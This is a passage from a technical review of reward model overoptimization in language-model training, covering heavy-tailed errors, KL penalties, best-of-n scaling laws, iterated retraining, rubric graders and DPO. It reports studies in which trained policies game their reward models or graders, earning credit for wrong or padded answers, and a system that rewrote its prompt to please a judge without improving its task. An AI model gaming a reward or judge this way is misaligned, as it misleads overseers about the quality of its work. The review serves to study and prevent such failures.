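Khalaf and colleagues simulated a similar error with real text. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and scored them with a small reward model. They defined the true reward as equal to the score, except in a top slice where it fell as the score rose. As n grew, true reward under best-of-n rose and then declined. They also tested a softer rule that sometimes picks a response other than the highest-scoring one. When the top slice was 5% of responses, this rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 draws onward.

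### How much weight does each error get?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive the corresponding result for the KL-penalized optimum. They assume that true rewards under the base policy are uniform between 0 and 1, and that predicted rewards have the same distribution. Each predicted reward also corresponds to exactly one true reward, so the reward model can put responses in the wrong order but never gives the same score to a good response and a bad one. Under these assumptions, c(u) is simply the true reward of the responses with score u, and the average true reward of the optimal policy is

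$$\frac{\int_0^1 c(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}.$$

The exponential factor comes from the formula for the optimal policy. At β = 0.1, an error at the highest score gets about 22,000 times the weight of an equally large error at the lowest score. Because the KL divergence is determined by the distribution of scores, it depends only on β and not on which responses the model misranks. For small β it is about log(1/β) − 1 nats.

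Zhang and colleagues compare reward models that reverse the order of the best responses with models that reverse the order of the worst. Because true rewards are uniform, the average true reward is also the win rate against a random base-policy response. Their formula gives these values:

| β | KL divergence (nats) | All correct | Top 10% reversed | Top 50% reversed | Bottom 90% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
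| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

A reward model that reverses the order of the bottom 90% of responses is wrong about most of them, yet at 3 nats it is almost as good as a perfect one. If the top half is reversed instead, the model helps a little at first, but under strong optimization its choices are barely better than random. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among high-reward responses, and that ranking the best responses correctly is enough to guide training. They find that a model that correctly identifies and orders the top 40% is close to optimal, however it ranks the rest.

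The column for the top 10% complicates this conclusion. Reversing the top 10% never lowers the average true reward by more than 0.1, because the responses that wrongly get the highest scores are still at the 90th percentile of quality. If the model instead gave the worst 1% of responses the highest scores and shifted all the others down slightly, the average true reward at β = 0.01 would be 0.37, compared with 0.91 when the top 10% are reversed. Errors among the top scores therefore do little harm when they only misorder excellent responses, but serious harm when they place terrible responses there.

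The assumption of uniform scores also affects which errors matter most. If predicted rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the optimal policy's scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 1/β. At β = 0.5 they center on 2, and only 2.3% of them are above 4. Errors at scores near 2 then matter more than errors at the extreme top, unless the developer lowers β further.

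### Rubrics that separate great responses from good ones

Training a reward model to rank the best responses requires examples of them, and the base policy rarely produces any. Stronger language models can supply them, but a reward model trained on their responses may learn superficial features of those models' style. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria, each list specific to one prompt. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

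GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt. It then compared a pair of responses from other models and added criteria based on what distinguished them. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the longer version, the process ran four times, each time with the two responses that scored highest under the current rubric. A final version took candidate responses from a wider set of strong models.

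For one medical prompt, two great responses tied under the initial rubric. The refined rubric separated them with a criterion for whether the response said that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on each set of rubrics. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. The first three columns of the table give the share of comparisons that the trained model won. The last two show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on which of two responses was better, with ties counted as errors.

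| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance | Agreement on stronger responses | Agreement on weaker responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| 1 good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

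In the cleanest comparison, using one great pair instead of one good pair made the rubric more accurate on strong responses and slightly less accurate on weak ones, and the trained policy improved in all three areas. This fits the theory. The last two rows fit it less well, because the diverse pairs produced the best policies even though agreement on strong responses fell slightly.

Better rubrics also delayed overoptimization. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubrics or with a single pair peaked early and then declined rapidly. Those trained with four diverse pairs held their gains until late in training, then declined.

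Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so that a mismatch between two judges would not affect the comparison. The win rates therefore measure agreement with GPT-4.1. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria from experts, provide a more independent check. They were 0.300 with the initial rubrics, 0.351 with four diverse pairs and 0.291 with one good pair. None of these results directly tests a regression-trained reward model.

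### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

The examples so far have specified which responses the model gets wrong. Other researchers treat the error as random noise and study how often it takes extreme values.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t eventually exceeds any exponentially decreasing function of t. Student's t-distribution is heavy-tailed. It resembles a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, but produces many more extreme values. A very high score could come from high quality, a large error or some of each. The most likely explanation is a mixture if errors are normal, but a single huge error if errors are heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed.

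The calibration curve makes this precise. Let the true reward T be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the predicted reward be T + E, where the error E is independent of T but can have any distribution. If p(s) is the density of predicted rewards, the same differentiation that produced Tweedie's formula gives

$$c(s)=-\frac{d}{ds}\log p(s).$$

Suppose E is normal with variance 3. Predicted rewards then have variance 4, and the curve is s/4, so responses that score 10 are worth 2.5 on average and those that score 20 are worth 5. Now suppose E follows a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which also has variance 3. For large s, the density p(s) falls as $1/s^4$, so the curve approaches 4/s. Responses that score 10 are then worth about 0.4 on average, and those that score 20 about 0.2. The mean squared error is 3 in both cases, but with the t-distributed error the highest scores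 carry almost no information about quality.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for an optimizer that accepts only responses scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of accepted responses returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail instead falls fast enough, as a normal distribution's does, and true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and "catastrophic" means only that optimization ends up no better than the base policy.

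### Why a KL penalty doesn't stop heavy-tailed errors

With heavy tails, a policy can get an arbitrarily high predicted reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy. The proof by Kwa and colleagues constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of predicted rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. The average predicted reward rises by at least about c. The cost in KL divergence is approximately

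$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\hat r>t)}.$$

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost approaches zero as t increases.

Suppose the base policy exceeds a predicted reward of t with probability 1/t³, and the new policy does so with probability c/t, where c = 10. With t = 1,000, the new policy exceeds 1,000 in 1% of its responses instead of one in a billion. Its average predicted reward rises by about 15 points, and its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the average again rises by about 15 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the base policy's probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would raise the average by about 10 points and produce a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

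The new policy behaves like the base policy at least 99% of the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true reward is light-tailed, its average under the new policy must approach its average under the base policy as the divergence between the two policies approaches zero. So predicted reward can increase without limit while average true reward hardly changes.

This result shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. In the second case, the policy depends on responses with a base probability of one in $10^{18}$, which ordinary sampling would never produce. Kwa and colleagues also note that other policies have high predicted reward, and that training may increase both the divergence and the true reward. They consider the failure likely if developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, because making rare errors more extreme may then be easier than writing better responses.

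Light-tailed, independent errors are surprisingly harmless under a KL penalty. The optimal policy multiplies base probabilities by

$$\exp\Bigl(\frac{T+E}{\beta}\Bigr)=\exp\Bigl(\frac{T}{\beta}\Bigr)\exp\Bigl(\frac{E}{\beta}\Bigr).$$

Because T and E are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of T. The average true reward at a given β is therefore the same as it would be with an error-free reward model, although the policy moves further from the base policy. This requires the average of exp(E/β) to be finite, which is always true for normal errors and never true for heavy-tailed ones.

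Limiting the range of scores prevents unlimited predicted reward. If predicted rewards lie between 1 and 5, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain at a divergence of D nats to $4\sqrt{D/2}$, which is 0.28 points at 0.01 nats. The output of a regression model trained on five-point ratings can be clipped to that range with little downside. But clipping does not make the top scores accurate. In the example with the top 1%, all scores were between 0 and 1, and true reward still fell to zero.

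### When errors depend on quality

The independence assumption is the weakest part of this theory. An invented citation makes a response look better but lowers its true reward, so the error grows as the true reward falls. If errors were independent of quality, selecting for large errors would at worst leave average quality at the base policy's level.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and show that it is not enough to assume, more weakly, that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Suppose true rewards are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model scores responses correctly if their true reward is below −1 or above 1, and adds normal noise with mean 0 and variance 4 to the rest. This error satisfies the weaker assumption, but very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors.

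The paper gives the limit of the average true reward as 0, but it is 1, because among the mediocre responses the best ones need the smallest errors to reach a high score. The example still supports the paper's point, since true reward stops growing. With the same noise everywhere, the model would be less accurate, yet true reward would grow without limit. If the noise affected only responses with true rewards between −3 and −2, the limit would be −2, far worse than the base policy.

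El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study errors that depend on the true goal. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal has the larger variance, optimization keeps improving the goal whatever the correlation between them. Otherwise, a strong negative correlation can make optimization lower the goal. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the calibration curve has a slope of −0.25, so any optimization is harmful.

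In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when the true goal is smaller. The true goal averages 1 before optimization, but this average falls toward the minimum possible value, 0, as the optimizer demands higher scores. In one version, it is about 0.01 once scores must exceed 10. Lighter tails make the decline faster in this case, the opposite of what we would expect from the theory for independent errors. To determine whether optimization does harm, we therefore need to know how good the responses with large errors are, as well as how heavy the errors' tails are.

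### Measured score distributions

Nobody can observe the error directly without knowing the true reward, so researchers have looked at the distribution of scores. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat version of Llama 7B.

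The OpenAssistant model's scores were approximately normal, and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were too. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues consider the Llama texts more relevant because they are closer to what a real base policy would produce.

They also searched directly for token sequences with high Starling scores. A policy that used the best one for 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama but raise the average score by less than 0.03. Heavy tails would have allowed a much larger gain at a much lower KL divergence. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and 16,000 samples are too few to show much about responses with a probability of one in a million.

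These results don't explain why optimizing against reward models causes overoptimization in practice, since independent, light-tailed errors would not cause it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. All ten score distributions had a longer tail on the right, with skewness, a measure of asymmetry, ranging from 0.07 to 1.76. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and an exponential one has 2. The skewness for ArmoRM, the regression model from earlier examples, was 1.06.

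This asymmetry is weak evidence of heavy-tailed error. Few tokens are sensible answers to the question, so even an accurate reward model should give most tokens low scores and a few high ones. The study also counted every token equally, though a base policy would almost never produce most of them. In eight of the ten models, scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. These models therefore made finer distinctions near the top of the scale, but those distinctions may not be correct.

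### Making the tails heavier on purpose

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend the theory to distributions whose tails fall roughly as $\exp(-t^\theta)$. Here θ = 2 corresponds to a normal distribution, and values below 1 give heavy tails. They prove that the average predicted reward of best-of-n grows at most in proportion to $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. From 16 to 10,000 draws, this bound grows by a factor of 1.8 for θ = 2 but about 120 for θ = 0.25. The growth is still limited because best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as before.

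For reinforcement learning, they replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient from the earlier error bound. In the example where the KL divergence needed to gain 15 points of predicted reward falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from about 11.5 to 18.4. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the gain in predicted reward, even with heavy tails.

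To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a small reward model, and measured quality with a stronger reward model not used in training. They made the tails heavier by raising the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of the responses, so it would not affect best-of-n.

With the transformed scores and a KL penalty, predicted reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base policy, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score usually rose and then leveled off. Adding heavy-tailed random noise to the scores instead of transforming them produced the same pattern.

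The transformation changes the scale of the scores as well as the shape of the tail. At a power of 8, scores of 2 and 3 become 256 and 6,561, so a gap of 1 point becomes a gap of more than 6,000. The researchers kept β at 1 throughout, so the KL penalty was negligible next to such gaps. Part of the collapse may therefore be due to the weak penalty.

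## What happens when real reward models are optimized hard?

When researchers optimize hard against a real reward model, true reward usually rises and then falls, while predicted reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this pattern in detail, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Paying people to judge every response in such a study would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, replaced the raters with a large reward model and defined its score as the true reward. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against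 each small reward model and recorded how the gold score changed.

They optimized with best-of-n, using up to 60,000 draws, and with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. To make the results comparable, they shifted all scores so that the base policy averaged 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter reward model, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a predicted reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado, with a predicted reward of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected a decent answer about a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. Results for single prompts vary erratically like this, and the smooth pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

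### Two curves for true reward

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants α and β depend on the optimizer and the reward model. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty in earlier sections. Roughly, α is how much true reward the policy gains per unit of d, and β is how quickly that gain shrinks with further optimization.

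The theory gives a reason to expect the square root. If true rewards are normal with variance 1 and the reward model is perfect, the KL-penalized optimum at K nats has an average true reward of √(2K), or about 1.41d. In the earlier Gaussian example, where noise made up half of the signal's variance, the average was exactly d. Noise therefore lowers α, but the average true reward still rises linearly with d.

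For best-of-n, the formula is the same as α√K − βK. The gain grows with the square root of the divergence and the loss grows in proportion to the divergence, so the loss eventually wins. The paper shows its fitted constants only in graphs, so the following table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2:

| Draws per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | Gain, α√K | Loss, βK | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
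| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 2.00 | 1.16 |

The true reward peaks at α²/4β, where the derivative α − 2βd is zero and so d = α/2β. In the example, the peak is a true reward of 1.25 at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. The curve is flat near the top, so a developer who used 60,000 draws would waste a lot of computation but lose less than 0.1 of true reward. Halving β would double the height of the peak and move it to 25 nats, which would take far more draws than is practical.

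The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the true reward is $\beta d$. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at a KL divergence of $d^2 \approx 20$ nats, and the true reward there is 1.8. With β = 0.3, the peak moves to 106 nats and the true reward rises to 3.1. Small errors in the fitted constants can therefore move the predicted peak a long way.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and only then collected results for up to 60,000, which the formula predicted well. Their reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very light optimization, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no good formula for predicted reward.

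### What changed the curves

Larger reward models withstood more optimization. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with the reward model's size, roughly as the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every size, and only β changed, falling as the reward model grew.

More training data also helped, though its effect on the constants was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new examples. Random guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

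Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal test loss would be equally robust, regardless of model size or amount of training data, and they found weak evidence for this. In the earlier worked examples, average error was almost useless for detecting a rare flaw. Both can be true, since reward models trained in the same way on the same kind of data may have rare flaws that shrink along with their average error.

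Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between predicted and gold scores was almost the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

A KL penalty did not help either. At any given divergence, penalized runs had higher predicted rewards than unpenalized runs but about the same gold score, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

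Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods were more similar at equal predicted reward, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already reported a similar result with human judges, who rated summaries from the two methods about equally good at the same average predicted reward, even though reinforcement learning had moved further from the base policy. In that study, optimizing against ROUGE, an older metric based on overlapping words, appeared to damage quality much sooner than optimizing against learned reward models.

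### Why did the gold score fall?

Gao and colleagues distinguish a shortfall in true reward from a decline. As in the earlier Gaussian example, independent, normally distributed noise alone would leave true reward below predicted reward, but optimization would never reduce it. They therefore interpret the difference between α and the slope of predicted reward as the effect of noise.

They attribute the decline, and so most of β, to failures outside the training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length even in answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

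The argument that normal noise can't cause a decline is solid, but the explanation that unfamiliar responses cause it is less certain. Heavy-tailed noise and errors that are larger for worse responses can also cause a decline, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the noise might not fit their assumptions. In best-of-n, responses "outside the training distribution" can only be very rare ones, because the training responses also came from the policy. The 90,000 training comparisons contain 180,000 responses, so a kind of response with a probability of one in 60,000 would appear about three times.

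Rater carelessness can't explain the decline, because the gold model's preferences were perfectly consistent. The small reward models didn't fully learn them. Real training adds human raters' errors, which this experiment leaves out. The gold model may also misjudge some responses. If a small reward model shares an error with it, both scores rise and the measured gap is too small. The measured decline is too large if the gold model scores good but unusual responses too low.

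### How much optimization can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They find that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)},$$

where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence the developer allows.

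The formula comes from a simplified model. There is a large set of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A policy can use the M comparisons to choose among the relevant responses, and its gain Δ is how far the average true reward rises above the base policy's. Two limits apply:

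$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K},\qquad \Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}.$$

The first limit holds because a policy close to the base policy can't have a much higher average reward. A standard inequality about KL divergence gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The second limit is the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt. The comparisons provide no information about the other responses, so choosing one of them yields only the average reward. At most, the policy can pick the best of about 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

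A developer should therefore let K grow in line with log(pM). Suppose p is 0.01 and there are 20,000 comparisons, so about 400 of the compared responses are relevant to each prompt. The two limits are then equal at 6.0 nats, or about 1,100 draws for best-of-n, and the gain can't exceed 3.5σ. With ten times as many comparisons, they are equal at 8.3 nats, or about 11,000 draws, but the maximum gain rises by only 18%, to 4.1σ.

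Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on comparisons. A small Qwen model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, arranged in 300 pairs per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each value of M, they applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. They then fitted straight lines to these peaks against √log M and three alternatives. The table gives the share of variance that each line explains.

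| Reward model and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, consistent labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

In the noisy condition, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preference. An idealized version of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, which reweighted the sampled responses, gave nearly the same results.

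The experiment clearly rules out gains proportional to M or √M. It barely distinguishes log M from √(log M), because the two are almost linearly related over this range, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for the larger reward models with consistent labels. Adding comparisons also meant adding prompts, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts.

The evidence for the rule about K is weaker. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peaks, but not how the divergence at the peak grew with M. A developer also doesn't know p, so the rule describes how the budget should grow but not where it should start. The theory also doesn't explain why true reward falls. The reward model in their proof predicts the conditional mean, so optimizing harder against it never lowers true reward on average, as in the earlier proof about a perfect squared-error fit. In their theory, true reward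 levels off when the data run out, and a decline requires a reward model that makes worse use of its data.

### Retraining on fresh labels

Developers can also collect labels on the optimized policy's own responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and the constants stay the same, the total is

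$$k\cdot\frac dk\Bigl(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Bigr)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

Retraining for k rounds adds βd log k to the true reward and does not change α. It should therefore reduce the errors that cause the decline but not the ordinary noise. With the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.4, four rounds would raise the true reward at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to 4.3.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining the reward model, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and reward models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model picked the better response in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model.

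In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats of divergence and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, and only a small gap remained between predicted and gold scores. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

Pooling the data from all rounds worked best, possibly because it made the dataset larger, and 1,000 comparisons is very little to start with. Fresh labels also helped in themselves, since the collapse disappeared even when Wolf and colleagues kept the dataset the same size by using only the newest labels or a sample from every round.

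These labels mostly corrected errors on the kinds of response the policy already produced. In every round, the distributions of predicted and gold scores first became more alike, then diverged again as the policy moved further away. This happened fastest in the first round. A retrained reward model is therefore more reliable around the responses in its new data, but the next round of optimization can take the policy beyond them.

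Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, some overoptimized policies never recovered, even with a better reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes training continues this way, but with short rounds that share a fixed total distance. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 training steps per round, giving the policy time to go wrong before new labels arrived. Their results therefore don't refute the formula, but they show that developers need to stop each round early enough.

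### Rubric rewards

The same rise and fall appears when a language model grades responses against a rubric, a weighted checklist. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded Qwen3-8B's answers to questions from a separate test.

On difficult medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A constant bias towards strictness or generosity would shift a judge's whole curve up or down, but it couldn't make that curve fall while the other rose. Yang and colleagues note, however, that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes. The optimized responses also became more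 uniform and template-like, which is consistent with the policy having found shortcuts.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how the errors accumulate. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, and used three leading models as a reference panel. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

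At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical test, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended. A grader can therefore judge most of the base policy's work correctly and still be wrong about most of the improvements it credits later in training.

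A better grader did not solve the whole problem. The three panel members preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but they preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubric. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less correct and 2.91 points less concise.

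About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include and about 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. The policy learned to write long answers that covered many points, some of them wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link as a correlation because they didn't retrain with different rubrics. The rubrics were missing criteria, much as MetricX-24's inputs were missing the target language.

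These studies also add evidence on policy size. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o-mini medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of wrongly credited criteria again rose by about 25 percentage points. Yang and colleagues saw true quality decline at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with no consistent trend across sizes. So far, larger policies have not exploited their reward models noticeably more, although all of these policies are small by current standards.

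Optimization can exploit a judge even without changing the policy's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that revised its own prompt to satisfy an automated judge. After one revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at finding defects, which was its task, did not change.

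### Methods without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. In DPO, a response's predicted reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one.

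Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also found overoptimization. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as divergence increased, and the smallest model deteriorated soonest. When divergence was only weakly constrained, the best policy often appeared after a quarter of the training data. The form of curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, and their form for best-of-n fitted about equally well.

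Among reward models of the same size, accuracy at predicting preferences had no clear relation to the quality of the resulting policy. This is a reason to be cautious about Gao and colleagues' tentative finding that test loss predicts robustness.

Such a method can go wrong without ever scoring a new response. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the starting policy produces the first two equally often. The data contain one comparison that favors the first over the second, one that favors the second over the first, and none that involve the third, so they give no evidence of whether the third is any good. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the first two responses, and it is lowest when they are equal. It is therefore just as low for a policy that produces each of them 1% of the time and the third response 98% of the time as for a policy that produces each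 of them half the time.

One of the methods, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces DPO's loss with a squared error. IPO models stayed closer to the starting policy and were less prone to overoptimization, and the largest showed little or none. But IPO's squared error pulls the difference between two responses toward a fixed margin rather than fitting ratings, so these results don't show how a regression-trained reward model would behave.

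### What about regression-trained reward models?

The experiments so far show that many kinds of reward model misjudge their top-scoring responses. They do not isolate any effect of training with squared error on ratings, because the learned reward models were trained on comparisons and the rubric graders were general-purpose language models. A limited literature search found no study that repeats Gao and colleagues' design with a reward model trained only by regression.

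In the closest experiment for language models, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*) trained one reward model on comparisons and another by squared error on the HelpSteer2 ratings, then combined their scores. They optimized a 2-billion-parameter model against the combined score, using prompts unlike the training data, and measured true reward with a 7-billion-parameter gold model.

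With best-of-n, at up to 405 draws, the combined score did worse than the comparison-trained model alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the regression model, which they had trained on far less data. Training a single network with one output for comparisons and another for ratings worked much better. The gold score rose under both optimizers, even when only the comparison output was used for scoring, so learning to predict ratings seems to have improved the network's internal representation. But the ratings contained information about correctness and verbosity that the comparisons lacked, so the benefit may come from that information rather than from squared error. The researchers did not optimize any policy against the regression model alone.

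In the earlier results for regression models, optimizing MetricX-24 alone failed because of a missing input, while optimizing ArmoRM worked well on math problems with definite answers, so neither result shows what squared error does in general.

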